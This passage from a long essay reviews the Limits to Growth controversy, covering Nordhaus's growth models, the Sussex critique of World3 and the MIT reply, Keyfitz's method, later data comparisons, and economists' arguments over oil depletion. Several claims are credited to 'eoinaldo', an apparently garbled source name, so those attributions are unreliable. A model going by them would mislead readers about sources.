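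Output growth is the sum of technical progress and the growth of each input multiplied by its share. Nordhaus then made three simplifications. Land is fixed, so it contributes nothing. Capital stays in a fixed ratio to output, so it grows at the same rate as output. The economy uses up a constant fraction of its remaining resources each year, so the amount it uses shrinks by that fraction annually. With g for output growth, h for technical progress, n for population growth and d for the depletion rate:

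g = h + 0.6n + 0.2g − 0.1d

Income per head stays constant when output grows exactly as fast as population, so that g = n. Putting n in place of g and rearranging gives the progress required:

h = 0.2n + 0.1d

If population grows by 1 percent a year and the depletion rate is 0.5 percent, technical progress has to be 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 percent a year to keep income per head from falling. In developed countries it had run at 1 to 2 percent. If progress stopped, income per head in this model would decline by about 0.3 percent a year and take over two centuries to halve. With progress of 1 percent a year, it would double in about 74 years.

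The required rate is so low because the calculation assumes a stock that would last 200 years at present use, a depletion rate of 0.5 percent, and assumes that use starts to fall at once. In World3's standard run, resource use keeps growing for decades.

The form of the equation matters more. It is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the inputs' shares never change, however scarce one of them becomes. If an economy halves its use of natural resources and keeps everything else the same, output drops by only 7 percent. If it cuts them by 99 percent, output drops by 37 percent. An economy that can lose nearly all its fuel and metal and still produce almost two-thirds as much is in no danger of collapse, but few engineers would consider it realistic.

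Nordhaus also worked out the opposite case, in which the resource is essential, meaning that each unit of output requires some minimum amount of it, however much of the other inputs is available. As an essential resource dwindles, its share rises toward one and the other shares fall toward zero. The same calculation then gives h = n + d. With population growth and depletion unchanged, the progress needed to hold income per head steady rises to 1.5 percent a year, six times as much as before and in the middle of the historical range.

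Nordhaus described several "lethal conditions", any of which ends in stagnation or decline. The first is an essential resource with no technical progress. Another is essential land, because income per head then falls as fast as population grows. A third combines essential resources with a population that rises whenever income does, which eventually leads to extinction.

The last condition concerns a pollutant that builds up toward a catastrophic threshold while emissions per unit of output stay the same. Nordhaus used carbon dioxide as an example, supposing that a doubling of its concentration would cause disaster. Nature could then safely absorb about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than the world was emitting. Unless emissions per unit of output fell, world output could never rise much above its 1992 level. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.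 Annual emissions have since risen well past 7.5 billion tons, so the world has not avoided this condition by holding emissions down, though this does not prove that the threshold exists.

World3 satisfied all four conditions. Doubling its resources or crop yields never prevented collapse because neither change made an input less essential or let technology keep improving. Nordhaus, himself a critic, wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. Whether it would happen depended on substitution, technical progress and how birth rates respond to income, and no model could settle those questions without evidence.

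Nordhaus gave another reason for caution about models of either kind, which was that their behavior can depend on the constants chosen. He used a three-equation model with diminishing returns to labor and births that rise with income. With the same equations, income per head grew steadily under one set of constants, rose and then oscillated under another, and fluctuated without any pattern under a third.

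### The drag on growth

Nordhaus assembled mostly reassuring evidence. Relative to wages, American coal and oil prices fell by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970. Most minerals and, to his surprise, farmland also became cheaper by this measure over the century, though standing timber became more expensive. Most of the declines stopped after about 1970, but he saw no general turn toward scarcity.

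Nordhaus compared expected growth from 1980 to 2050 with growth in an imaginary world where resources stayed as plentiful as in 1980. The difference, which he called the growth drag, was about 0.31 percentage points a year. Half of it came from energy, and the rest from land, local pollution, minerals and climate change. He added no separate amount for entropy, the physical tendency of usable energy to dissipate, which the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had presented as the ultimate limit on civilization. Nordhaus argued that the cost of scarce fuel already covered it and that the sun supplies far more energy than people use. Under the limits he counted, income per head would grow by about 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.6, and world output in 2050 would be 19 percent lower than without them.

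Nordhaus called these figures extremely tentative, and they omit tropical deforestation, plagues and the loss of genetic diversity. For climate change he took 2 percent of income in 2050 as a reasonable compromise between rough estimates. He still wrote that it would be reckless to dismiss environmental warnings out of hand, because mistaken cries of wolf in the past do "not mean that the woods are safe." The new warnings also differed from the earlier ones. Owners of oil and copper raise their prices as supplies tighten, but nobody owns the atmosphere, and governments had been poor at making polluters pay.

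The economist Martin Weitzman, commenting on Nordhaus, thought the method understated the damage from pollution because it counted what countries spend on cleaning up. Weitzman argued that when cleaning up is difficult, it makes sense to respond partly by producing less, and that this lost output never appears in the accounts. In a theoretical model, he found that the true drag could be two or three times the spending. He gave no total of his own, but tripling Nordhaus's figure for local pollution would raise the overall drag from 0.31 to about 0.40 points, and Weitzman agreed that his correction would not come close to reversing the result.

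Another commentator, Robert Stavins, found that overshoot and collapse might occur in some living species. Some animals need large numbers to find mates and outbreed their losses, so once a population falls below a critical size, it keeps shrinking on its own. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without having to shoot every bird. Stavins thought minerals were much safer, though they are commonly called exhaustible, because their owners have a reason to conserve them and buyers have a reason to switch to substitutes.

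Weitzman also asked why economists and ecologists disagreed so sharply if the question was one of fact. He suggested that ecologists find a limit to growth in every species they study and see no reason to exempt humans, while economists know a history in which substitution and invention overcame obstacles. He sided with the economists and expected about the same modest slowdown as Nordhaus, but with less confidence. Nineteenth-century classical economists had believed that limited land would eventually halt growth, and Weitzman thought that the profession could reverse itself again.

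## The Sussex group's Models of Doom

Researchers at the University of Sussex in England criticized both World2 and World3 in papers published in the journal *Futures* in February and April 1973. The first papers appeared ten months before Nordhaus's paper on World2. The researchers belonged to the Science Policy Research Unit, which the economist Christopher Freeman had founded in 1966 to study how research and invention change economies. Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973) collected the papers in a book, *Thinking About the Future*, published in the United States as *Models of Doom*. Its editors were Freeman; Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist; Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who chaired the project; and Keith Pavitt, a specialist in science policy.

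By MacNeil's count, thirteen people wrote the fourteen chapters of *Models of Doom*. Dennis and Donella Meadows had visited Sussex in July 1972 and given the group technical papers on World3. Dennis Meadows left with the impression that the Sussex researchers broadly agreed with *The Limits to Growth*, but they decided that the Meadowses would prefer frank criticism to flattery. The American edition includes a 24-page reply from the MIT team. Hayes, in *American Scientist*, considers the Sussex book the most carefully argued of the rebuttals and notes that it is longer than *The Limits to Growth*.

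### Five sectors

The Sussex researchers examined World3 sector by sector. The population sector fared best. William Page, who reviewed it, mostly doubted that anyone could forecast population over the long term, since earlier attempts had all failed. He suspected that the MIT figures would prove too low, but their forecast for 2000 was too high.

The resource sector did much worse. Meadows and colleagues had put coal, oil, iron and building stone into a single stock. This was generous in one way, because it let any material replace any other until the whole stock was gone. But the team also fixed the size of the stock at the start and made each remaining unit more expensive to extract. *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman 1974) summarized the Sussex chapter on energy, in which Surrey and Bromley estimated that probable undersea deposits could triple the MIT figure for oil. Oil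 from shale and coal would add still more.

The team used a single pollution variable to cover everything from pesticides to reactor waste. Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair concluded, in a passage that Hecox quotes, that this sector "advances neither our understanding of pollution, nor of its interaction" with the rest of the world. They argued that most pollution is local, and that people who live beside a filthy river demand action long before the global average becomes dangerous. That is a good objection for rivers and city smoke, but Sinclair went too far when he argued that pollution should count only as a local concern because nobody had precise global data. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and the Mauna Loa observatory was already measuring it precisely.

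Marstrand and Pavitt argued that continued improvements in farming would delay any physical limit on food production until after 2100, the last year of the model's runs. They thought the main obstacles to feeding people were social and political. Food per head has kept rising since, which so far supports their argument.

Julien and Freeman wrote the chapter on capital, and they thought this sector largely determined how the whole model behaved. Several of its constants had little evidence behind them. In the model, three dollars of industrial capital always produce one dollar of output a year, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found ratios from 2 to 8 even within the most industrialized countries. Consumers take 43 percent of industrial output every year. As countries grow richer, they divide their investment among farms, factories and services in a pattern that the modelers took from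 data on 58 non-communist countries for 1968 alone.

The oddest case is the average working life of a factory, which Meadows and colleagues put at 14 years, using figures for 1967. They had also tried 21 years, but the simulated world then collapsed in 1970. Since the real world had not collapsed, they concluded that 14 years was probably right. About 7.1 percent of industrial capital wears out each year with a 14-year life, and about 4.8 percent with a 21-year life. At the same rate of investment, the longer life therefore makes industry grow almost 2.4 percentage points faster a year, leaving it about five times as large after the seventy years from 1900. Meadows and colleagues had said that the numbers mostly affect the timing of events, and here a poorly measured number moved the collapse by more than half a century.

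Julien and Freeman also thought, wrongly, that it was inconsistent for the team to recommend longer-lasting goods as part of the solution. In the equilibrium runs, the team limited investment to replacing worn-out capital, so longer-lasting machines saved materials instead of speeding up growth.

The Sussex group had a stronger objection to World3's assumptions about returns on investment. In the model, extra investment yields steady returns in industry and services but falling returns in farming and mining, and returns never increase in pollution control. The MIT team replied that people use the best land and ore first, and that technical progress, which had so far more than offset the rising costs, was slowing down. Julien and Freeman answered that nobody knew the new long-term trend, even for industry.

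### Improving several sectors at once

Meadows and colleagues had found that each remedy they tried eventually ran into another limit. To test whether this was inevitable, Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow changed several sectors of World3 together. They assumed that new technology would give access to minerals in the oceans, make goods last longer and increase recycling, while governments extended pollution control and raised food production. Population in the altered model kept growing until at least 2150, whereas growth in all of the MIT team's own runs with combined remedies had stopped before 2100.

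The Sussex researchers differed mainly in letting technology keep improving, as Boyd had done with World2 the year before. In Freeman's summary, adding technical progress to every part of the model "has the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes." This slightly overstates the result of the run, which postponed the catastrophes for at least another half-century.

The standard run's 250-year supply of resources allows a rough estimate of how fast improvements in resource use would have to come. If industrial output grows by 4 percent a year from 1970 and the resources needed per unit of output fall at a steady rate, resource use grows at the difference between the two rates.

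| Yearly fall in resources per unit of output | Yearly growth in resource use | Supply runs out about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 percent | 2030 |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 2060 |
| 3 percent | 1 percent | 2095 |
| 4 percent | None | 2220 |

On these figures, an improvement of 2 percent a year delays exhaustion by only thirty years, and delaying it past 2100 takes slightly more than 3 percent. In World3 the rate must be higher still, because industry declines before the stock runs out. At 3 percent a year, each unit of output in 2100 would need about a fiftieth of the resources it needed in 1970. The model does not rule out such a reduction or make it likely.

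Cole and Curnow also changed the model's constants one by one. The constants for capital and resources affected the outcome far more than the others, and those most open to dispute were often the most influential. According to eoinaldo, the results became inconsistent when they divided the world into richer and poorer countries.

### Starting the model in 1850

Cole found only two pieces of real data in World2, the world population figures for 1900 and 1970. World3 had about three times as many equations, but he thought its data were no better. The World3 team often had figures for many countries in one year and treated them as if they showed how a single country changes over time.

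A backcast tests such a model by starting it in the past and comparing its output with what happened. According to eoinaldo, when the Sussex researchers started the model in 1850 instead of 1900, it produced a collapse in 1970.

The significance of this result depends on the starting values, which eoinaldo does not give. If the run began in 1850 with the figures for 1900, everything would happen fifty years early, with World2's decline moving from about 2020 to 1970, and the test would not show whether the model was sound. If the run used real figures for 1850, the result would be a serious failure, and the model's birth and death rates may be one reason to expect problems. World population was roughly 1.25 billion in 1850 and grew by about half a percent a year for the rest of the century. At World2's normal rates it would have grown by 1.2 percent a year and reached its 1900 level in the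 early 1870s.

The writer Kevin Kelly later made a similar claim about World3, that starting it in 1600 or 1800 produces a collapse about a century later. Donella Meadows accepted that the model could not simulate the Industrial Revolution and whatever came after it. That limit is reasonable, since an equation for modern industry need not fit earlier centuries, but the admission is awkward because the dispute was about whether the next two centuries would again change the relationships that the model held fixed.

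Cole and Curnow also ran the model backward in time, and it gave a larger population for 1880 than the world had in the 1970s. Dennis Meadows objected that such a run was meaningless because every relationship works in reverse, so that deaths add to the population. Cole and Curnow replied in *Nature* in May 1973 that a model with no element of chance can be traced backward without altering its constants.

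They were right that the calculation is possible, but it is a poor test of a model. If a stock of machines wears out by 7 percent a year while factories supply new ones at a steady rate, an error in the starting number shrinks by 7 percent a year in a forward run and soon stops mattering. In a backward run the error grows by about 7.5 percent a year, so an error of 1 percent becomes more than 4 percent after twenty years and about 160 percent after seventy. Even a correct model would therefore give an absurd past if its figure for the present were slightly off.

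### Malthus in, Malthus out

Freeman's verdict on the models was "Malthus in, Malthus out". He and Julien explained that clearly pessimistic data and constants can only give pessimistic results, and that the model's rigidity makes the effect stronger. They were accusing the MIT team of making doubtful choices that mostly pushed World3 toward collapse, whereas careless errors would have pushed it in all directions.

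The criticism was partly about values. Freeman called the neutrality of a computer model "as illusory as it is persuasive" and wanted readers to look for the political bias in any study of society, whether stated or not. In World3, people at a given income spend the same share of output on food and services for two centuries, whatever their culture. The model's global averages don't show how food is distributed. Several contributors accused the MIT team of working in the interests of the world's elite. Harvey Simmons, a Canadian political scientist visiting Sussex, compared the team's message to a religious vision, with utopia just visible through the fire and brimstone.

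Jahoda thought the most important omission was deliberate adaptation. People who find conditions intolerable change their politics, habits and technology. She argued that these changes had produced history's great breaks with the past, while there was no example of a sudden break in the physical world. Hecox pointed out that the critics never explained why they could ignore World3's delay between the start of a problem and the time when societies recognize it. With such a delay, people may begin to adapt only after the damage has become irreversible, however inventive they are.

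The contributors disagreed about what the MIT team meant. Sinclair wrote that the team explicitly rejected the possibility that better social controls would reduce the risk of disaster. Simmons thought it was calling for political solutions. Page defended it, saying that most of the "doomsday" authors were describing what could happen if nobody acted.

*Models of Doom* also conceded that population and industry cannot grow exponentially forever on a finite planet. Freeman, quoted by Hecox, called the model "one of the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science." He and Julien credited the MIT team with showing that solving one problem can make another worse, and they regarded the predicted catastrophe as one possible future. Jahoda worried that gloomy forecasts would paralyze governments, but she also worried about the effect of her own side's criticism. She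 warned that the errors of Forrester and Meadows did not mean that "we can sit back and relax."

The Sussex group rejected the urgency of the physical limits and the idea that zero growth was the right goal for everyone. Freeman wanted governments to pay for research as insurance against reaching those limits.

### The reply from MIT

The MIT team first disputed the standard of proof, accusing Sussex of attacking "the straw man of perfection" and of wanting models for precise, short-term prediction. Like Forrester, they argued that governments were already making long-term decisions with worse models. But this is little reason to trust a rough model when reasonable alternative assumptions produce opposite results.

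They answered that a model can leave out prices and go directly from a shortage to the change in behavior that higher prices would cause. Julien and Freeman objected that price changes often exaggerate a shortage, so people would respond more strongly than the model allowed.

The MIT team's reply was mainly about technology, which Freeman had also identified as the main difference between the groups. The team denied having left it out. Thirty years later they wrote that the 1972 model had included health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources from the beginning. They had made recycling, pollution control and unusually large gains in crop yields optional because in 1972 these were not yet proven technologies that anyone with the money could adopt.

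The team saw technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed." They argued that somebody has to see a problem, pay for the research and persuade people to use the result, which might itself do harm. They said that Sussex treated technical change as a free and purely beneficial force that could push back physical limits forever. They added that a model could naturally show exponential growth if exponential technologies were built into it.

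That last point applies "Malthus in, Malthus out" to the Sussex group itself, and it is sound. But the MIT team had claimed that its conclusion would hold if the assumptions changed.

In their reply, the MIT team also argued that the disagreement went beyond the model to different ideas of what human beings are, which better data would not reconcile. They attributed to Sussex the view that intelligence sets people apart from the rest of nature and lets them overcome one obstacle after another. The MIT team saw people as one species among many, dependent on natural processes that they only partly understand. They thought either side could find support for its view by looking at the same world. David Harvey, a Marxist geographer, came to a similar conclusion in 1974, when he attributed most of the difference between the models to one group's pessimism and the other's optimism.

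There is some truth in this, but how quickly societies notice a danger and respond to it can be studied, even if the evidence is mixed. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, thirteen years after chemists first warned about them, which supports Jahoda's view. Carbon dioxide emissions, however, were still rising more than sixty years after the readings at Mauna Loa began, which supports the Meadows team's view.

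### Sussex's optimism as an assumption

Recent critics have taken the MIT side of this argument. MacNeil contends that the Sussex researchers put too much weight on precise data when they judged World3, then ignored their own standard when they assumed technical progress. He calls the result "toxic techno-economic positivity", a habit of treating innovation as good by default, and thinks it became a norm in innovation studies, the field Freeman helped to found. Adrian Smith and Adrian Ely, who work at the same Sussex unit today, wrote in 2025 that their predecessors' faith in technology "has not aged well." They say the group also hoped for a fairer distribution of wealth between rich and poor countries. In their account, free-market policies later prevented this, but government policy retained the belief that technology can separate economic growth from environmental damage.

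Cole and Curnow did apply a double standard. They complained that without firm evidence any relationship between pollution, farming and industry "must be arbitrary", but they had no firm evidence for their own rates of improvement. They admitted that some of their changes might look over-optimistic, and defended them as a counterweight to the pessimism of the original. *Models of Doom* said it was not unreasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within thirty years, and that if fusion took longer, people could turn to the oil sands of Alberta, heavy oil in Venezuela, oil shale and liquid fuel from coal. Fusion did not arrive in time, but oil sands did become a large source of fuel. The Sussex researchers were therefore right about supply, though burning that fuel adds carbon dioxide, the global pollutant that Sinclair's argument had left out.

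MacNeil also cites the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, who in 2020 found no evidence that the world economy can keep growing while its total resource use falls. If they are right, the improvements in the table above have so far been too slow to stop total resource use from growing.

Still, the two groups had different things to prove. Julien and Freeman wrote that the Sussex runs were tests of the model, not new predictions. To show that World3 could not establish a coming collapse, the Sussex group needed only assumptions that were about as defensible as the MIT team's but did not lead to collapse. They would have needed much more to show that technology would prevent a collapse, and passages like the one on fusion move toward that stronger claim.

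### Keyfitz and the dominant variable

By the mid-1970s several more groups had built world models, whose results ranged from mass starvation to prosperity for two or three times the existing population. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz, whose fitted curves McGinnis had used against the book, belonged to neither camp. In *Understanding World Models*, Keyfitz (1977) remarked that "one can find a simulation that leads to any given degree of disaster." He wanted users to be able to find out what drove each model without reading volumes of documentation that no one could keep in mind.

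His method treats the model as a black box. The user picks an input, such as the growth of energy supply, runs the model with a low value and then a high one, and records how much each output changes. Repeating this for every input gives a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. The user then reorders the table to put the largest effects at the top left, and discards the rows and columns that hardly matter. If one row contains nearly all the large numbers, that input almost alone determines the outcome. Finally, the user checks whether a small model built from the remaining inputs behaves like the original.

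Some inputs matter only in combination. To find these, Keyfitz proposed measuring the effect of more food when energy is plentiful and again when it is scarce. If the two effects differ, food and energy interact, and changing only one input at a time would not reveal the interaction.

Keyfitz proposed this procedure but did not carry it out, and he called his quick diagnoses of existing models over-simple. He attributed the early collapse in Forrester's model to a low stock of natural resources and little allowance for replacing one resource with another. The Bariloche model, from Argentina, assumed plentiful resources and showed no such collapse. In their experiments, Cole and Curnow also found that resources were among the most powerful inputs.

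Economists could build their conclusions into their models too. Keyfitz described TEMPO, a simulation of 19 countries in which slower population growth always raised income per head. Its developers took the agreement among such different countries as a sign that the result was robust. Arthur and McNicoll had traced the agreement to the production function, which had the same Cobb-Douglas form that Nordhaus would use in 1992. With that equation, more workers mean less output per worker unless capital grows to match, so the simulation had to produce the same result for all 19 countries.

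Keyfitz argued that nothing in mathematics makes the difference between two quantities more stable than the quantities themselves. He was answering modelers who said they were comparing policies, not forecasting, and who hoped the difference between two runs would be reliable even if neither run was. He also explained why such models seemed more certain than the research behind them. A scholar who does not know how much falling infant mortality lowers the birth rate can suspend judgment, but a modeler has to enter a number before the model will run.

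He projected world population by hand to show what simpler methods could do. He started with 1.1 billion people in developed countries, growing by 0.7 percent a year, and 2.9 billion in developing ones, growing by 2.4 percent, and assumed both rates would fall linearly to zero by 2050. This gave 6.1 billion people in 2000 and 7.9 billion in 2025. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 8.2 billion. The calculation fits on a page, and readers can change its one large assumption and see the effect.

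### World3 against the data

Interest in World3 revived when researchers began comparing its old curves with what had happened. Graham Turner (2008), a physicist at Australia's national research agency, compared three of the original scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported that the standard run matched closely. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington extended the comparison by about two decades, using scenarios from a later version of the model. The data came closest to two scenarios, one that ended in collapse and one in which technology kept the decline much milder.

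Arjuna Nebel and colleagues went further in 2023 by readjusting World3's constants to fit recent data. The new version still overshot and collapsed, an outcome eoinaldo describes as similar to the original. In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) also compared four of the 1972 scenarios with actual data, and called the debate over the book unsettled. *50 years after the limits to growth report*, a summary of their review, describes growing evidence for the "Limits to Growth hypothesis", meaning that continuous growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. A person can accept that hypothesis because of climate change or species loss without accepting World3's curves.

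The close match is weaker evidence for collapse than it looks. The standard run shows population, food and industry rising between 1970 and 2000, as they did, but almost any model that continued existing trends would show the same, including one without limits. Turner's comparison could count against the scenarios in which governments halt growth from 1975, but everyone already knew that governments had not done so. It could not be used to distinguish a coming peak from continued growth, just as the old census counts could not be used to choose between Keyfitz's two curves.

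Even with nearly fifty years of data, Herrington could not distinguish a future that ends in collapse from one in which technology largely prevents it, which was the point Sussex and MIT had disagreed on in 1973. Readjusting the constants does not help, because a model whose structure produces a peak will still produce one, only later if growth has continued.

Better evidence comes from turning points that the model placed at dates now past. In the 1992 version, food per head was supposed to peak in 1994, but it did not. The original standard run will soon allow a clearer test, because its population starts to fall steeply around 2030, while the United Nations expects the real population to keep growing until the 2080s.

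## Economists and the oil depletion forecasts

Most of the dates in World3's projections fell well into the twenty-first century, but oil depletion forecasters gave years and quantities that could be checked much sooner. Economists objected that these forecasters misunderstood reserves and prices. The economists also made their own oil forecasts, and several of those failed too.

### Hubbert's curve

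M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the best-known forecast to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) reasoned that yearly output from any fixed stock begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and that the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total amount ever produced. Knowing the total therefore limits the range of possible curves.

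Hubbert put the total for the United States at 150 billion barrels of crude oil, of which producers had pumped 52.5 billion by the start of 1956. A roughly symmetrical curve peaks when half the oil is gone, which here meant 75 billion barrels. Reaching that point would take another 22.5 billion barrels, or about nine years of output at the 1955 rate, and Hubbert's curve peaked in about 1965. In case his total was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels, but this moved the peak only to about 1970. For the world he assumed 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives the height of that peak as 12.5 billion barrels a year.

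Hubbert did not expect industry to decline as oil ran out. He assumed that breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, would soon be standard. By his calculation, 553 tons of uranium could then replace all the coal, oil, gas and water power that Americans would use in 1956.

### Reserve lifetimes and the warnings of 1977

*The Limits to Exponential Growth*, a chapter of *The Limits to Growth* by Meadows and colleagues, listed 455 billion barrels of known oil reserves, enough for 31 years at the rate of consumption at the time. If consumption kept growing by 3.9 percent a year, the reserves would last 20 years from 1970, until 1990. Five times as much oil would last 50 years, until 2020.

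Critics have often treated the earlier date as a prediction. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article claiming that the Club of Rome had expected oil to run out by 1990. But Meadows and colleagues warned that actual supplies would depend on much more than these figures. They illustrated this with a small model of chromium that included prices, better mining and substitution. In that model, the price stays low at first and then climbs steeply, and mining practically ends after 125 years. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. The team had therefore considered prices, though not in World3 itself, and expected them to make little difference.

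In April 1977 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted in *The International Energy Situation* that demand for oil would substantially exceed the world's capacity to produce it by 1985. The agency expected that importers would want 47 to 51 million barrels a day by then from the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which had produced 34 million a day in 1976. It also expected the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, until then net exporters, to import 3.5 to 4.5 million barrels a day.

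In *The Energy Problem*, a televised address on 18 April, Carter (1977) told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out." He said world oil production could probably rise for another six or eight years, but demand would overtake it at some point in the 1980s. He added that if consumption grew by 5 percent a year through the 1970s and 1980s, the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of that period.

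A month later, the Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, a project based at MIT with about 75 participants from 15 countries, published *Energy: Global Prospects 1985-2000* (1977). The workshop concluded that oil supply would cease to meet demand between 1985 and 1995. According to *Hanging together*, an article on the project, the participants estimated how much oil each country would need to import after sensible conservation, and the total was more than the non-Communist world could supply.

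Experts disagreed about these warnings from the start. In a review titled *CIA's "The International Energy Situation"*, Netschert found the CIA's report less pessimistic than Carter had implied and noted that it left out newly discovered resources. The agency's own *Comparative Analysis of 1985 Oil Forecasts* showed that the CIA's estimate of the need for OPEC oil was higher than those of four other studies, mainly because of the agency's view of the Soviet Union. Reporters could not check the report before Carter's speech because, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency had orders to withhold it until afterward.

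Geologists were divided too. Vincent McKelvey, who headed the US Geological Survey, was much more optimistic than Hubbert about American oil. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, Carter's administration dismissed McKelvey in 1977 and cited Hubbert's forecasts as a reason to deny subsidies to domestic oil companies.

Economists objected to how the workshop treated prices. *World oil production*, a *Scientific American* article, explains that both of the workshop's main scenarios held the real price of energy constant until 1985, and one held it constant until 2000. Demand can exceed supply by any amount while the price is fixed, but a price that is free to move rises until buyers want no more than sellers offer, so scarcity makes oil expensive instead of leaving demand unmet at the going price. The CIA's analysts accepted this point, writing that sharply higher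 prices would ration the available supply.

### Reserves as an inventory

Morris Adelman, an economist at MIT, thought Hubbert and the Meadows team had also started from the wrong quantity. Proved reserves are the oil that companies have already located and can recover profitably with existing methods. In *Oil Resource Wealth of the Middle East*, Adelman (1992) compared them to an inventory, which firms spend money to replenish as they use it up. The Dallas Fed (1996), summarizing his work, put the usual stock at about 15 years' supply. Because companies replenish their reserves, a 31-year reserve is a poor guide to when oil will run out.

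Adding Adelman's figures for the Middle East to those for the rest of the non-Communist world gives these totals, in billions of barrels:

| | Reserves at start | Added | Produced | Reserves at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–70 | 272 | 353 | 104 | 521 |
| 1971–80 | 521 | 219 | 171 | 569 |
| 1981–90 | 569 | 519 | 162 | 926 |

Over thirty years these countries produced 437 billion barrels, far more than their original reserves, and finished with more than three times those reserves. The figures also undermine Carter's arithmetic. If consumption had grown by 5 percent a year from the 60 million barrels a day he cited for 1977, the world would have used about 385 billion barrels by the end of 1989, well short of its proven reserves. His claim is nearly correct only if the count begins in 1970.

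The reserve additions of the 1980s are somewhat suspect. Most came from the Middle East, where several governments announced huge increases while OPEC members were bargaining over production quotas and larger reserves strengthened a country's claim. Adelman used this jump to ridicule the US Geological Survey, which in 1984 had given only a 5 percent chance that 199 billion barrels remained to be discovered and developed in the region. Governments then reported additions of 289 billion within five years. This is a poor example if much of the increase was political, but the argument does not depend on it, because producers outside the Middle East started with 89 billion barrels, pumped 280 billion and still had 263 billion left.

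Most of the additions came from old fields. California's Kern River field, discovered in 1899, was estimated in 1942 to have 50 million barrels of oil remaining. Over the next 49 years it produced 900 million barrels and still had about 700 million left. Adelman admitted that Kern River was not typical.

Adelman wrote that "minerals are inexhaustible," meaning that companies stop investing when extraction becomes too expensive and leave the rest in the ground, so nobody ever uses the last barrel. People who depend on oil are still at risk, since high costs can close an industry as surely as an empty well can. Adelman's answer was to watch the cost of adding reserves. Companies exploit the biggest fields first, which should push the cost up, while better knowledge lowers it. Adelman thought the effect of knowledge had been stronger so far, but that it "need not keep winning forever."

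### The cartel explanation

Economists who argued that oil was not running out had to explain why its price had quadrupled. In *The Strengths of OPEC*, a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1975, Adelman attributed the increase to "the greatest monopoly in history." By the middle of that year, OPEC's members were producing about 26 million barrels a day and leaving another 12 million of capacity idle, almost a third of the total, yet they raised the price in September. A shortage of oil in the ground would not explain the unused capacity.

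Production costs support the same conclusion. Adelman estimated that adding a barrel a day of capacity in the late 1980s took about $10,000 of investment in the United States or the North Sea, but only a little over $200 in Saudi Arabia. He calculated that a producer could break even at a price per barrel of about a thousandth of that investment, or roughly $10 in the United States or the North Sea and 20 cents in Saudi Arabia. In a competitive market the Saudis would have expanded first, but they held back while companies drilled in the North Sea.

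Economists still argue over how to describe this behavior, but none of the following explanations depends on the world having been short of oil. In the late 1970s Ali Johany attributed the price rise to a change of owners. He argued that foreign companies had pumped as fast as they could because they feared nationalization, while governments could wait. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that OPEC rarely if ever constrains its members' output. The Joint Economic Committee's *OPEC and the High Cost of Oil* (2005) treated OPEC as a cartel and pointed out that it was producing barely more crude than in 1977.

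In an interview quoted by an essayist in The New York Review of Books, Dennis Meadows replied that dwindling oil and gas reserves had made the Arab embargo possible. The essayist objected that he had not explained how, but there is a plausible explanation. Until the end of the 1960s, Texas kept much of its oil production capacity idle, and the United States could use it in an emergency. An Arab embargo in 1967 accomplished little. By 1973, American production had peaked and the spare wells were already running. Declining American fields thus helped give OPEC its power, even though the world had plenty of oil. Meadows and his colleagues had also written in 1972 that resources might cause political trouble long before they were economically exhausted.

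### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out when the owner of a fixed stock of oil should sell it. Suppose a barrel sells for $10 more than it costs to extract. An owner who sells it now and invests the $10 at 5 percent interest will have $10.50 next year. The owner does better to sell now unless he expects the barrel to earn more than $10.50 above its extraction cost next year. When all owners reason this way, they shift their sales between years until the price minus the cost of extraction rises at the rate of interest.

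At 5 percent, $10 of oil in the ground is worth $20 after about 14 years and $40 after about 28. The price that buyers pay can rise much more slowly, because the rule applies only to the part of the price above extraction cost. If a barrel sells for $12 and costs $10 to extract, the owner's $2 grows to $4 in 14 years, and the price rises only to $14.

Under Hotelling's rule, a market could manage scarcity because owners who expect a shortage hold oil back, so the price starts to rise before the shortage arrives. The rule also led Solow to remark in 1974 that a monopolist is the conservationist's friend, since a monopolist usually sells less and makes the stock last longer. By that reasoning, OPEC's limits on output helped conserve oil, which the Meadows team wanted.

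The system works only if owners have reasonable expectations and secure property. The essayist in *The New York Review of Books* doubted that their expectations were reasonable. Copper cost about $2,000 a ton in December 1973, more than $3,000 the following April and $1,500 by the end of 1974. These swings had little to do with how much copper was left, and a mining company could hardly use such prices to plan decades ahead.

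The record before 1970 did not follow the rule either. Adelman found that the market value of American oil in the ground stayed flat from 1947 to 1972, whereas 5 percent growth would have more than tripled it. He concluded that oil was not behaving like a fixed stock. The reserves added over those years favor his conclusion over the pessimistic explanation that the owners had failed to foresee scarcity.

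### A backstop and Solow's two cases

Nordhaus extended Hotelling's reasoning in a 1973 paper on the allocation of energy resources by introducing what he called a backstop technology, an energy source that costs more than oil but is practically unlimited. His main candidate was the breeder reactor. Once oil becomes as expensive as the backstop, people switch, so the backstop's cost sets a ceiling on the price of oil.

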